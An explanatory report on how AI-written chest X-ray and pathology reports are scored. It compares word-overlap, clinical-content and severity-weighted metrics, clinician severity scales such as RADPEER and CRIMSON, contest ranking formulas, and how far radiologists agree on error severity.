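# Weighting dangerous errors when scoring AI-written diagnostic reports, and the effect on model rankings

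## How AI-written diagnostic reports are scored

In a diagnostic report, a specialist describes what a medical image or tissue sample shows and what that means for the patient. Radiologists write these reports about X-rays and scans, and pathologists write them about tissue viewed under a microscope. AI systems now draft them too, most often for chest X-rays, and developers compare the systems by scoring each draft and averaging the scores over many patients. Some scoring schemes count every error equally, while others give extra weight to errors that would change a patient's treatment or endanger the patient. When all errors count equally, a system that makes few errors but misses emergencies can rank above one that makes more errors, all of them harmless.

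### The draft and the reference

A radiology report usually has two parts. The findings section lists observations, such as a nodule, fluid around a lung or the position of a tube. The impression section gives the radiologist's conclusion, often with a likely diagnosis and a recommendation. Most scoring assesses individual observations, which researchers call *findings* wherever they appear in the report.

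Evaluators score an AI-written report by comparing it with the *reference report*, which a clinician has already written for the same image. A *missed finding*, or omission, is something in the reference report that the AI report leaves out. A *false finding*, or commission, is something in the AI report that the reference report does not support. The two reports can also share a finding but differ on a detail, such as which lung it is in.

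*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (2026), a study of emergency patients, includes a case with both missed and invented findings. A 35-year-old man had chest discomfort, and his X-ray showed an enlarged heart and fluid around the left lung. Several AI models missed some or all of this. Another model, MedVersa, described it correctly but also reported a collapsed lung that the man did not have.

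The reference report is convenient to score against, but it is imperfect. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), other radiologists checked the original human reports and found at least one error in more than 10% of those on abnormal X-rays. If the reference omits something real, an AI report that includes it is scored as having a false finding. Differences in style also cause problems. In the emergency study, the radiologists' median report was 5 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 10 to 275 words. Much of a 275-word draft will have no counterpart in a 5-word reference, whether or not it is true.

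### Families of score

The oldest scores measure word overlap, and Tran, Pal and colleagues (2026) describe the common ones in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*. BLEU measures how many of the AI report's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the reference, with a deduction for brevity. ROUGE gives more weight to how much of the reference the AI report recovers. Neither uses medical knowledge. "There is a pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung, with air trapped around it) shares three of its four words with "there is no pneumothorax" but means the opposite. "Both lungs are fully expanded" shares no words with "there is no pneumothorax" but means much the same.

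A second approach compares clinical content instead of words. The program CheXbert labels each report for 14 observations, such as pneumonia or a fracture, and evaluators compare the labels. RadGraph extracts entities (body parts and observations) and the relations between them, for example that an opacity lies in the left lung. The usual summary is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the AI report's content that matches the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's content that the AI report recovers), so a low value for either lowers the score. *HARE* (Kim, Ong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar entity-and-relation score for pathology reports.

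Composite scores combine several metrics. RadCliQ combines BLEU, RadGraph F1, BERTScore and a similarity score based on CheXbert to approximate a radiologist's overall judgment. BERTScore compares the meanings of words using numerical representations of them.

More recent metrics use a large language model as an *automated grader* to compare the two reports. In GREEN, the model lists the errors, sorts them by type and marks each as clinically significant or not. In RadFact, the model checks whether one report supports each statement in the other.

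Rubrics are written lists of criteria, each with a value. MedReason26, a 2026 contest on medical questions rather than reports, has a language model grade open-ended answers against a rubric and then averages the results over all cases. Rubric writers have to decide what each criterion is worth, so they can readily weight errors by severity. The older families are *accuracy-only metrics*, which count matches or errors without regard to consequences.

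### How researchers check a score against clinicians

A metric is useful if it puts reports, or models, in roughly the order that clinicians would. Rank correlation measures this on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Suppose radiologists rank three models A, B, C, best first, and a metric ranks them A, C, B. There are three pairs to compare. Both orders have A above B and A above C, but they disagree about B and C. Kendall's tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

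tau = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33

Spearman's rho uses how many places each model moves. Here A stays put while B and C move one place each, so the squared moves add up to 2, and for *n* models the formula gives:

rho = 1 − (6 × 2) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5

The same disagreement therefore gives a tau of 0.33 but a rho of 0.5, so a tau from one paper isn't comparable with a rho from another. Small samples also make chance agreement more likely. With only three models, a metric that ranked them at random would match the radiologists' ranking exactly one time in six.

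In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) used tau to compare metrics with six radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors, on 50 cases with four sets of AI reports. GREEN reached 0.62 to 0.70 depending on the set, RadGraph 0.41 to 0.64 and BLEU 0.13 to 0.52. These results broadly fit the review by Tran and colleagues, which puts the ordinary (Pearson-type) correlation with radiologists' ratings below 0.35 for BLEU and at about 0.72 for RadGraph F1. The order of the metrics is still unsettled, because findings on RadCliQ conflict. The review cites work that found it the closest of all to human judgment, but Baharoon and colleagues got only 0.12 to 0.35 for it.

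These taus also apply to ranking individual reports. Ranking models is different because each model's score is an average over many reports. Averaging tends to cancel out the metric's random mistakes, but not a consistent failure to detect certain kinds of error.

### Two reports with one error each

Severity is one such blind spot. Baharoon and colleagues contrast a missed life-threatening pneumothorax with a missed age-related calcification of the aorta. To see how the different families of metrics score a pair like that, consider a 75-year-old patient whose reference report reads: "Large left tension pneumothorax. Moderate right pleural effusion. Mild atherosclerotic calcification of the aortic arch, in keeping with age." A tension pneumothorax is a collapsed lung with pressure building up in the chest, and it can kill quickly. A calcified aorta is ordinary at 75 and doesn't change the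 patient's care.

Draft 1 leaves out the pneumothorax but otherwise matches the reference report word for word. Draft 2 leaves out the finding about the aorta instead. Each draft misses one finding and adds no false ones, so a plain error count gives them the same score. An F1 score over findings also ties them at 0.8, because both have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3.

Word overlap is worse than a tie, because a recall-based score is higher for the draft that could lead to the patient's death. The reference has 19 words, 4 on the pneumothorax and 11 on the aorta. Draft 1 omits the pneumothorax and so recovers 15 of the 19 words, while Draft 2 omits the aorta and recovers only 8.

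GREEN marks each error as significant or not, which should distinguish this pair. It would not distinguish the missed pneumothorax from a missed pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), which may well change treatment but is seldom as urgent.

There is a little direct evidence that existing metrics do poorly here. Baharoon and colleagues wrote three test cases on this point, in which three cardiothoracic radiologists had agreed on the right order of the drafts. BLEU, ROUGE-L, RadGraph and GREEN failed all three, BERTScore passed one, and CheXbert and RadCliQ passed two. But three cases are very few, and the same team designed both the test and a severity-weighted metric that passes it.

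Averaging makes the problem worse. Tension pneumothorax is rare, so missing every case barely lowers a model's average score over thousands of mostly routine X-rays.

### What competition rules reward

Public competitions show how developers actually rank systems. ODIN 2026, a group of challenges at a medical imaging conference, asked for reports on three-dimensional scans of the jaw and on orthodontic images. Bolelli, Ben-Hamadou and colleagues, in *ODIN2026 Challenge*, give "systematically surfacing critical findings and risks" as one of the benefits they hope for. The first phase of ODIN 2026's ranking rules uses this formula:

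final score = 0.8 × RadFact F1 + 0.2 × average of BLEU-4 and METEOR

METEOR also measures word overlap, but it allows for synonyms. The 0.8 weight on the factual part shows that the organizers care more about facts than wording, but all facts count the same. Suppose a draft leaves out one of a reference's ten statements and adds nothing false. Recall is 0.9, F1 is about 0.947, and the draft loses about 0.04 points on the factual part. The loss is the same whether the missing statement concerns an old filling or a wisdom tooth whose root touches a nerve.

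In the second phase, maxillofacial surgeons compare reports from up to seven of the best methods. They see two anonymous reports side by side and vote for one or declare a tie, and the votes determine the final order. A surgeon can vote against a report that omits something dangerous, but the rules set no criterion for weighing the severity of errors. If the formula ranks a cautious system eighth, the surgeons never see its reports.

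The pathology contest REG 2025 used a different recipe. Its organizers wrote in *REport Generation in pathology using Pan-Asia Giga-pixel WSIs* (2025) that BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE are inadequate for medicine. They nonetheless gave two of the three a combined 30% of the REG Challenge 2025 score:

ranking score = 0.15 × (ROUGE + BLEU) + 0.4 × KEY + 0.3 × EMB

KEY is the number of keywords the two reports share, divided by the number that occur in either. EMB measures how close the two texts are in overall meaning, using a language model's numerical representations of them. The organizers consulted clinical experts when choosing the weights, but the weights apply to kinds of similarity, and no term depends on how an error would affect the patient. A draft that omits one of a reference's four keywords and adds none loses 0.1 points through KEY, whether the missing word is "carcinoma" or "biopsy".

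REG Challenge 2025's *Final Leaderboard* (2025) lists scores of 0.8494, 0.8472 and 0.8415 for the top three teams in the second test phase. These gaps are too small to tell from the scores alone which system missed fewer cancers.

When the organizers announced the 2026 successor, REG² (*Pathologist REasoning-Guided REport Generation Challenge*, 2026), they conceded that the 2025 metrics did not capture clinical correctness or the "omission of safety-critical findings", and they moved the emphasis to the reasoning behind a report. In *VLM3D*, Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026) note that no radiologist evaluated the output in the 2025 edition of their contest on chest CT and brain MRI, and they added expert evaluation of the top methods for 2026.

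### What clinicians find when they grade the output

Grading by clinicians is expensive and still uncommon. Only 4 of the 14 report-generation models that Tran and colleagues reviewed had any human evaluation. They searched the literature in 2024, so the proportion may have risen since. Their review includes one direct comparison of clinically significant errors, in which AI reports averaged 0.29 errors each and the originals averaged 0.10. They take this as a sign of weakness in complex cases.

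Tanno and colleagues tested a model called Flamingo-CXR on X-rays from a hospital in Boston and a hospital group in India. Sixteen radiologists took part, and two reviewed each report without knowing whether a human or the AI had written it. They marked each passage they disagreed with, gave a reason, wrote a replacement and recorded whether the error was clinically significant. The study's figures of 0.29 and 0.10 cover only the abnormal X-rays from Boston. On the Indian X-rays, the AI reports had fewer errors than the human ones.

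| X-rays | AI reports: all errors | AI reports: significant errors | Original reports: all errors | Original reports: significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, abnormal | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| India, abnormal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| India, normal | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

*Average errors per report, from Tanno and colleagues.*

The table gives a rough first indication of how severity affects comparisons. In each row, the side with fewer errors overall also has fewer significant ones, so counting only significant errors doesn't change the order, but it can change the size of the gap. On abnormal Boston X-rays, the AI reports had about three times as many errors as the originals, both in total and among significant errors. On normal Indian X-rays, they had slightly under half as many errors in total but only about an eighth as many significant ones, though this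 last ratio is very rough because the figures are so small.

The comparison was not quite even because the original radiologists could consult patient histories and earlier scans, while Flamingo-CXR had only the current image at reduced resolution. The raters also labeled any error "clinically significant" if it was potentially harmful or would influence a clinical decision, so the label covered both a missed tension pneumothorax and a missed reason for a follow-up scan.

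*Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) used a narrower label, "critical error". Nine radiologists reviewed 600 chest X-ray studies without knowing whether a person or an AI model called MAIRA-X had written each report. They judged 97.4% of sentences acceptable in the AI reports and 97.8% in the human ones. The rates of critical errors were 4.6% for the AI reports and 3.0% for the human ones. The researchers call those rates comparable, and with errors this rare, 600 studies are probably too few to settle whether the difference is real. If it is, the AI reports contained critical errors about one and a half times as often as the human ones, even though the sentence scores were nearly equal.

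## How clinicians define a dangerous error

Radiologists were grading each other's mistakes before AI systems wrote any reports, and some of the scales now applied to AI drafts grew out of that practice. The scales differ in what they grade as well as in where they set their thresholds. Some grade the finding by how much danger the patient is in, some grade the error itself, and others grade the action that would follow or the harm that might result. The same error can therefore be grave on one scale and trivial on another, even if everyone agrees about the patient's condition.

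### Grading a colleague's reading

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a US professional body, runs a peer-review program called RADPEER. A radiologist who reads a new scan often has earlier images of the same area for comparison, and can score the earlier interpretation at the same time. The ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* defines five scores, and its *RADPEER User Instructions* give examples of each kind of discrepancy.

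| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the reading | None needed |
| 2a | Understandable miss, unlikely to be significant | Old, healed fracture of a long bone, apparent on a single view |
| 2b | Understandable miss, likely to be significant | Early lung cancer on a chest CT, visible in retrospect |
| 3a | Radiologists should get this right most of the time; unlikely to be significant | 2 cm bone cyst on a knee MRI |
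| 3b | Radiologists should get this right most of the time; likely to be significant | Small subdural hematoma (bleeding over the surface of the brain) on a head CT |

Every RADPEER score above 1 combines a number for how excusable the mistake was with a letter for how much it matters to the patient. An overlooked cancer scored 2b is much worse for the patient than an overlooked bone cyst scored 3a, even though 3a looks like the worse score. Anyone who borrows RADPEER to measure danger should use the letter, because an understandable miss can harm the patient just as much.

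Some of the ratings will surprise people outside the field. For example, a missed 3 cm thyroid mass on a chest CT is rated 3a, while a missed 2 cm lymph node beside the aorta is rated 3b.

The scores cover overcalls as well as misses. In one 3b example, a radiologist mistook a skin fold on a newborn's X-ray for a collapsed lung, and the baby then received a chest tube. Knowing that the error led to the tube makes it easy to rate as "likely to be clinically significant." Someone comparing an AI draft with a reference report usually has to guess what a doctor would have done next.

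*Disease probability-enhanced follow-up chest X-ray radiology report summary generation* also uses the name RADPEER, but for a different scale. Two radiologists graded AI-written summaries on five levels that run in the opposite direction, from 1 for an important discrepancy likely to affect the patient's management to 5 for complete agreement. Level 3 is meant to be better than level 2, but level 2 is a discrepancy "unlikely to affect patient management" and level 3 is a "minor discrepancy with clinical impact". The older system in the comparison had a median score of 2 and the two new ones had a median of 3. Taken literally, this means the typical summary went from being unlikely to affect the patient's care to affecting it. The radiologists may well have followed the numbers rather than the descriptions, but in that case the descriptions don't define the levels.

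*The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* describes a scale based more closely on consequences for the patient. Two senior radiologists compared preliminary on-call reports with the corrected versions and assigned each discrepancy to one of five levels. A score of 2 meant an added secondary diagnosis, such as a mucus-filled cyst in a sinus when the referring doctor had asked about a stroke. A score of 3 meant a clinically unimportant change of interpretation, such as from "radiopaque foreign material" to surgical clips. A fracture missed in the preliminary report scored 4, and the top score meant a clinically important discrepancy.

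Pathologists who review each other's slides commonly sort discrepancies into just two levels. A discrepancy is major if it would change the patient's treatment or outlook, as when the first pathologist called a cancer benign, and minor if it would not, as when the two pathologists gave the same harmless growth different names.

### Minutes, hours or days

The ACR has a second scale, which classifies findings rather than mistakes. Radiologists sometimes need to do more than file a report, because a finding is urgent or the referring doctor isn't expecting it. *Actionable findings and the role of IT support* (2014), the report of an ACR working group, calls such findings "actionable" and sorts them by how soon someone has to communicate them and make a decision.

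Category 1 findings need attention within minutes. They could lead to death or significant illness without prompt attention, according to Fierce Healthcare's *IT's role varied in delivering actionable imaging findings*. A slide presentation published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2016) gives bleeding inside the skull as an example. The American College of Radiology's *Communication of Actionable Information* describes Category 2 findings, such as an unexpected bowel obstruction or abscess, which need attention within hours, and Category 3 findings, such as a suspected cancer, which can wait for days.

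These categories are attractive for scoring AI reports because radiologists already know them and they depend on the finding alone. A grader can label each finding in the reference report and then check which ones the draft left out. But the categories measure how quickly a doctor must act, not how much harm an error would do. Suspected cancer belongs in the slowest category because a few days' delay in communicating it makes little difference once the radiologist has recorded it. If the report omits the cancer, months could pass before anyone notices, and by then the patient may have lost the chance of a cure.

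A scale based on urgency tends to understate the danger of missing slow but deadly diseases. RADPEER avoids this problem by giving the letter "b" to both a missed early lung cancer and a missed brain bleed, but it has no way to mark the brain bleed as more urgent.

### Two levels for AI reports

The simplest scales for AI-written reports also have two levels. ReXVal, the data set of six radiologists' error counts used to test CRIMSON and other metrics, separates clinically significant errors from the rest.

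A later benchmark, ReEvalMed, draws the same kind of line, using criteria its developers worked out with clinicians. As Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, an error is significant if it could materially affect diagnosis or treatment, such as describing a benign-looking lesion as malignant or substantially changing its size. Insignificant variations include synonyms, equivalent descriptions of a body part and negligible differences in measurement.

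The distinction between significant errors and harmless changes is harder to apply than it sounds. Lu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, study the benchmark's cases and describe patterns for each. In one pattern for a significant error, a "left upper lobe nodule" becomes a "pulmonary nodule". In one pattern for a harmless change, a "hepatic lesion in segment 7" becomes a "right hepatic lobe lesion". Both rewrites keep the abnormality but describe its location less precisely. The lung example loses more, including the side of the body, so the distinction is defensible, but a surgeon planning to remove the liver lesion would still want to know the segment.

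Like GREEN's labels, a two-level scale can't separate degrees of danger among the significant errors. Lu and colleagues asked their automated graders to use a third level, "critical", but defined it as internal contradictions that severely undermine trust in the report. An error that would meaningfully alter a clinical decision counts as "significant", however dangerous the decision. They merged the critical and significant levels when they computed results.

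### More levels, and CRIMSON's four

ReFiSco, a 2023 data set of corrected and scored radiology reports, and FineRadScore, a 2024 metric, use more severity levels, ranging from no error to emergent (needing immediate treatment). In FineRadScore, a language model corrects the draft line by line and gives each correction a severity level. Baharoon and colleagues object that the model assigns these levels without explicit guidelines from clinicians or comprehensive information about the patient. Two corrections at the same level may therefore have little in common beyond the model's rating.

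Extra levels also help only if the people using the scale keep them. To compare FineRadScore with other metrics on ReEvalMed, Lu and colleagues had to reduce its levels to two. They tried every possible cut-off and kept the one that best balanced catching significant errors against tolerating harmless variation, which counted levels 2 and above as significant. That is a sensible way to compare metrics, but the boundary came from performance on a test set, not from a clinical argument about level 2.

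Baharoon and colleagues adapted the levels of their metric, CRIMSON, from ReFiSco, with advice from attending cardiothoracic radiologists. CRIMSON grades every abnormal finding in either report and ignores normal findings, because radiologists vary in how many of those they mention.

| CRIMSON level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Needs immediate intervention or threatens life | Tension pneumothorax |
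| Actionable, non-urgent | Changes the patient's management but is not immediately critical | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) |
| Non-actionable | Minimal clinical impact, but worth recording | Cervical rib (an extra rib at the base of the neck), correctly placed tube or other device |
| Expected or benign | Normal for the patient's age, or no effect on care | Degenerative changes in the spine, tortuous (winding) aorta |

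The two lowest levels are separate, although neither affects treatment, because radiologists differ a great deal in whether they mention a worn spine in an elderly patient. Penalizing a draft for leaving it out would mostly measure whether the AI system shares one radiologist's habits. Failing to mention a correctly placed tube matters more, because the next doctor may want to know that somebody checked it.

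The line between the top two levels matters more. "Urgent" corresponds closely to the ACR's "minutes" category, and "actionable, non-urgent" covers most of what the ACR divides between hours and days. For instance, CRIMSON puts a nodule at the same level as a consolidation, which is often a sign of pneumonia. *Develop a process for communicating results based on criticality*, a guide for doctors from the insurer ProAssurance, lists pneumonia as something to communicate within hours, while the ACR allows days for a suspected cancer. An unexpected abscess is harder to place because it needs treatment soon but perhaps not immediately, and the definitions leave the choice of level to the grader.

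CRIMSON has the same problem with urgency. It ranks a nodule that turns out to be an early cancer one level below a tension pneumothorax, whether or not the draft mentions either finding. In this report's terms, CRIMSON would class missing the nodule as a management-changing error and only missing the pneumothorax as a dangerous one.

### When a wrong detail counts

A draft can also mention the right finding but get a detail wrong. CRIMSON checks eight kinds of detail: location or side, extent, descriptive features such as shape, measurements, degree of certainty, too cautious a diagnosis, too bold a diagnosis, and comparison with earlier images. It classes a wrong detail as significant if it could alter treatment or management, and as negligible otherwise.

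Baharoon and colleagues give rules for the common cases. They count naming the wrong lung as significant, and confusing "apical" (at the top) with "lateral" (toward the side) within the same lobe as negligible. Writing "small" for "large" is significant because it affects urgency, but writing "tiny" for "small" is not.

For lung nodules the rule is numerical:

- For a nodule under 6 mm, an error of more than 2 mm is significant.
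- For a nodule of 6 mm or more, an error of more than 4 mm is significant.

If a draft overstates a nodule's size by 3 mm, the error is significant when the true size is 5 mm but negligible when it is 10 mm. This makes sense, because 3 mm is a much larger share of the smaller nodule. Like any fixed thresholds, these produce awkward cases near the edges. Reporting a 7 mm nodule as 11 mm counts as a negligible error because the difference is exactly 4 mm, even though the draft overstates the size by more than half. Baharoon and colleagues base the thresholds on a 2017 guideline from the Fleischner Society, a group of chest imaging specialists. That guideline covers nodules found on CT, whereas CRIMSON scores reports on chest X-rays.

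### Grading advice by what the doctor would do

The most detailed severity scale comes from a study of AI consultation advice, not report writing. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) used 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. For each case, it listed the things a doctor might plausibly do, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or referring the patient. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9.

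The scale combines the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, in which experts judge whether an action's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm, with a World Health Organization classification that defines mild, moderate and severe harm. The direction from the midpoint of 5 shows which kind of error is possible, and the distance from 5 shows how bad it would be.

| Rating | What the advice should do | Error | Potential harm |
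|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Recommend the action | Omission | Severe |
| 8 | Recommend the action | Omission | Moderate |
| 7 | Recommend the action | Omission | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Either; the experts are uncertain | None | None assigned |
| 3 | Avoid the action | Commission | Mild |
| 2 | Avoid the action | Commission | Moderate |
| 1 | Avoid the action | Commission | Severe |

For a simple urinary tract infection, the appropriate actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Leaving out any of these is an error of omission, while prescribing opioids for the pain or sending the patient to the emergency room is an error of commission.

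A harder case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. One AI system advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Another advised giving it more slowly, with drugs to reduce any reaction. Advice like the second can be wrong in two ways, by recommending a dangerous action and by leaving out the safe one.

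The scale counts omissions as errors, so giving no advice can be rated harmful. When Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who never recommends anything, they found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. They classed an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, so an omission rated 9, 9 and 8 counted as moderate.

Combining two judgments into one number loses information. A physician may be certain that a scan is pointless but think it would do the patient hardly any harm. On an appropriateness scale, that certainty would push the rating toward 1, but here a 1 means severe harm, so the physician has to choose something like 3. The physicians were also told to ignore money and strain on the health system, which removes the most common objection to a pointless scan. The cases were mostly puzzling outpatient problems of low urgency, so the scale has had little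 testing on the emergencies that dominate the top level of CRIMSON.

### Grading a wrong diagnosis by its outcome

In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) graded wrong answers to 169 text-only multiple-choice questions. 34 language models answered the questions. Two board-certified radiologists and a senior resident judged what would probably happen if a clinician adopted each wrong option as the final diagnosis.

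- **High severity:** it could plausibly lead to substantial harm, major diagnostic delay, or inappropriate management with meaningful clinical risk.
- **Moderate severity:** it could lead to delay or suboptimal management, with limited or reversible impact.
- **Low severity:** it would be unlikely to make a meaningful difference to the patient.

Because the top class includes "major diagnostic delay", a wrong answer that postpones a cancer diagnosis for months can count as high severity, even though the ACR would allow days to report the suspicion.

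The three raters put 23% of the wrong options in the high class, 52% in the moderate class and 25% in the low class. These percentages cover all 572 wrong options in the set, three for each of 104 questions and four for each of the other 65. Each option counts once, whether 30 models chose it or none did, so the percentages don't show what share of the models' mistakes was dangerous.

The moderate class is probably also too large. When the three raters each chose a different rating (high, moderate or low), Farajiamiri and colleagues took the middle one, which is always moderate. Agreement among the raters was only slightly better than chance, and Farajiamiri and colleagues call the severity results exploratory.

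### One finding, two mistakes

Consider a reference report that reads "large left apical tension pneumothorax". One draft puts "lateral" for "apical", a small slip about an urgent finding. Another draft puts "right" for "left". Applying the definitions above gives roughly these grades:

| Scale | What it grades | "Lateral" for "apical" | "Right" for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACR categories | The finding | Minutes | Minutes |
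| CRIMSON, level | The finding | Urgent | Urgent |
| CRIMSON, detail | The error | Negligible | Significant |
| ReEvalMed | The error | Insignificant | Significant |
| RADPEER, letter | The error's likely significance | a | b |
| NOHARM | The action | No error if the treatment is the same | Severe, if the advice is to treat the wrong side |
| Farajiamiri and colleagues | The outcome of a wrong diagnosis | Nothing to grade | Nothing to grade |

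Both drafts mention the pneumothorax and name the right disease, so grading only the finding or only the diagnosis would not separate them. A scheme that graded only the finding would either pass both drafts or penalize both as errors about an emergency. CRIMSON avoids this by grading the finding and the detail separately. It still rates a wrong side as only "significant", whether the finding is a tension pneumothorax or a nodule.

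How severely to score a pneumothorax reported on the wrong side depends on whether a doctor checks the draft before acting on it. Baharoon and colleagues designed CRIMSON for drafts that a radiologist will check. A draft that names the wrong side still draws the radiologist's attention to the pneumothorax, and the image shows which side is correct, whereas a draft that omits it gives no such prompt. Wu and colleagues instead measured the harm that would follow if a doctor carried out the advice unchecked. In that case, a wrong side could be as bad as an omission, or worse, because the doctor may put a needle into the healthy side of the chest while the collapsed lung goes untreated.

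Some scales grade the whole report, which makes single errors harder to trace. In RadPref, a set of 100 comparisons that Baharoon and colleagues built to test CRIMSON, three radiologists rated each draft from 1 to 5. The lowest rating covers drafts that are "completely wrong or clinically dangerous", so a draft that describes another patient and an otherwise excellent draft with one lethal omission could both receive a 1.

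### How the patient changes the grade

The same finding can also deserve different grades in different patients. CRIMSON treats a calcified aorta as expected or benign in a 75-year-old, but can grade it as actionable, non-urgent in a 25-year-old, because calcification is unusual that early and may be a reason to investigate. Age alone moves the finding up two levels, from a level that the score disregards to one for findings that change care.

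The indication, meaning the reason for the scan, can have a similar effect. The sinus cyst in the on-call CT study was a side issue because the doctor had asked about a stroke. In a patient with months of facial pressure, the same cyst might explain the symptoms.

The seriousness of a missed finding also depends on the patient's medical history, as RADPEER's examples show. Free air in the abdomen can mean a perforated bowel, which is an emergency. On the day after abdominal surgery, it is usually left over from the operation, so missing it then is only a 3a. Missing a 1.5 cm mass in the adrenal gland is a 3b if the patient also has a mass in the lung, because it could mean that a cancer has spread.

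Baharoon and colleagues wrote three test cases in which the correct ranking of the drafts depended on the patient's age or indication. CRIMSON ranked the drafts correctly in all three, and none of the eight other metrics they tried got any right. This is unsurprising because CRIMSON receives this information and its rules require the grading model to use it, while the older metrics mostly just compare two texts.

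CRIMSON can use context such as the patient's age only when the data set supplies it. Sometimes the report text is enough because the radiologist has included a phrase such as "in keeping with age". If the reference report lists only "aortic calcification" and the patient's age is missing, a grader has no sound basis for judging whether omitting the finding matters.

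## How far clinicians agree on severity

A severity-weighted score penalizes an error more heavily only if someone has labeled it dangerous. If two clinicians would label the error differently, the score depends partly on which of them labeled it. Published agreement figures range from barely better than chance to nearly perfect, but they measure different things, and some of the highest are weak evidence that clinicians agree on severity.

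### Allowing for chance

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two people choose the same label. It can be misleading when one label dominates. If 95% of reports are harmless, two raters who call every report harmless will always agree, and will miss every dangerous one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label.

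In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), a study of a chest X-ray model, two radiologists independently sorted 100 of the model's reports into four categories: immediate risk to the patient (such as a missed pneumothorax), long-term risk (such as an unreported enlarged heart), both, or neither. They chose the same category for 55% of the reports, but correcting for chance agreement gave a kappa of only 0.303, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 35% agreement. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.446.

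The same two radiologists also graded errors in shortened reports that listed only the abnormal findings. They agreed 79% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.095. Most of the shortened reports had no errors, so chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement.

One radiologist's results can also depend heavily on whether a single type of error counts. The first radiologist in *TransXplainRRG* found 34 reports free of risk when errors about tubes, pacemakers and other devices counted, and 50 when they didn't.

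### Radiologists grading other radiologists

Radiologists agreed poorly in a test of RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scale. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 subspecialist radiologists scored the same 25 cases from a quality-assurance database. They had the images, the reason for each scan and a description of the discrepancy. Kappa was 0.11 on the full scale and only 0.20 when the scores were reduced to two classes, according to whether a case would go on to further review. In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy.

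These figures may slightly understate agreement, because every case had already been flagged as discrepant and kappa tends to be low when the cases are all of one kind. They also don't isolate agreement about harm. The two-class version separated scores of 3 and 4 (the scale then had a fourth level) from lower scores, so it reflected how excusable the mistake was, not the letter for clinical significance. Still, using RADPEER scores as severity labels would require better evidence than this.

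### Agreeing on the error but not its importance

The clearest evidence on AI-style reports comes from *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote three altered versions of each of 100 reports on CT scans of the chest or abdomen, planting up to seven errors in each version. Two radiologists from a group of four read each version without knowing which errors were planted. They logged every error they found and marked it significant if it would change the patient's management or follow-up.

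The researchers then used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly the two radiologists ranked the reports. Tau was 0.69 for rankings based on all errors, but 0.40 for rankings based only on significant errors.

Part of that drop may come from the design. The number of planted errors varied widely, which makes it easier to agree on which reports had more. Significant errors averaged fewer than one per reading, so a single disputed label could change a report's rank a lot. The language model was also supposed to plant only significant errors, but the radiologists rated just 29% of the 1,582 errors they logged as significant. They considered 71% of the false findings insignificant, often because the added finding was benign. A benchmark that used the planned severity would have penalized most of these false findings too heavily.

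The radiologists agreed much better when they ranked the three versions of a report by faithfulness to the original (tau = 0.65). This is mildly encouraging for anyone who only wants to rank models, but a fairly faithful report can still omit the one finding that matters.

The gap was smaller on RadPref, the set of chest X-ray comparisons that Baharoon and colleagues built to test CRIMSON. Corbière and colleagues calculated an average tau of 0.89 between pairs of its three radiologists for all errors, and 0.77 for significant ones. RadPref's radiologists labeled missed and false findings by urgency, which may have helped them agree on significant errors. X-ray reports are also shorter than CT reports, and each comparison was between drafts from two different AI models, so the better draft may often have been obvious. The figures don't show which of these factors explains the smaller gap.

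ReXVal is harder to assess, and it matters more because researchers have tested so many metrics on it. According to *FineRadScore* (2024), radiologists compared 200 drafts with their reference reports and counted the significant and insignificant errors in each of six categories. Corbière and colleagues cite a tau of 0.81 between the radiologists, but that figure covers all errors together and doesn't show how often the six radiologists agreed that an error was significant. Judging by the CT reports and RadPref, agreement on significance alone is probably lower.

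ReXVal's format also hides some disagreements. *ReEvalMed* (2025) notes that the data set gives only the final counts, with no reasons for calling an error significant. If two radiologists each recorded one significant omission, they may have meant different omissions.

In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists rated each report as having a clinically significant error, having only insignificant errors, or being acceptable. Overall agreement was moderate. For one report, the first radiologist corrected an insignificant error, the second found a significant omission, and the third changed nothing.

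### What 95.5% concordance means

One of the highest published agreement figures comes from research on AI consultation advice, not report writing. In the NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each possible action on a 9-point scale without seeing each other's ratings. The researchers collected 12,747 ratings and report 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions.

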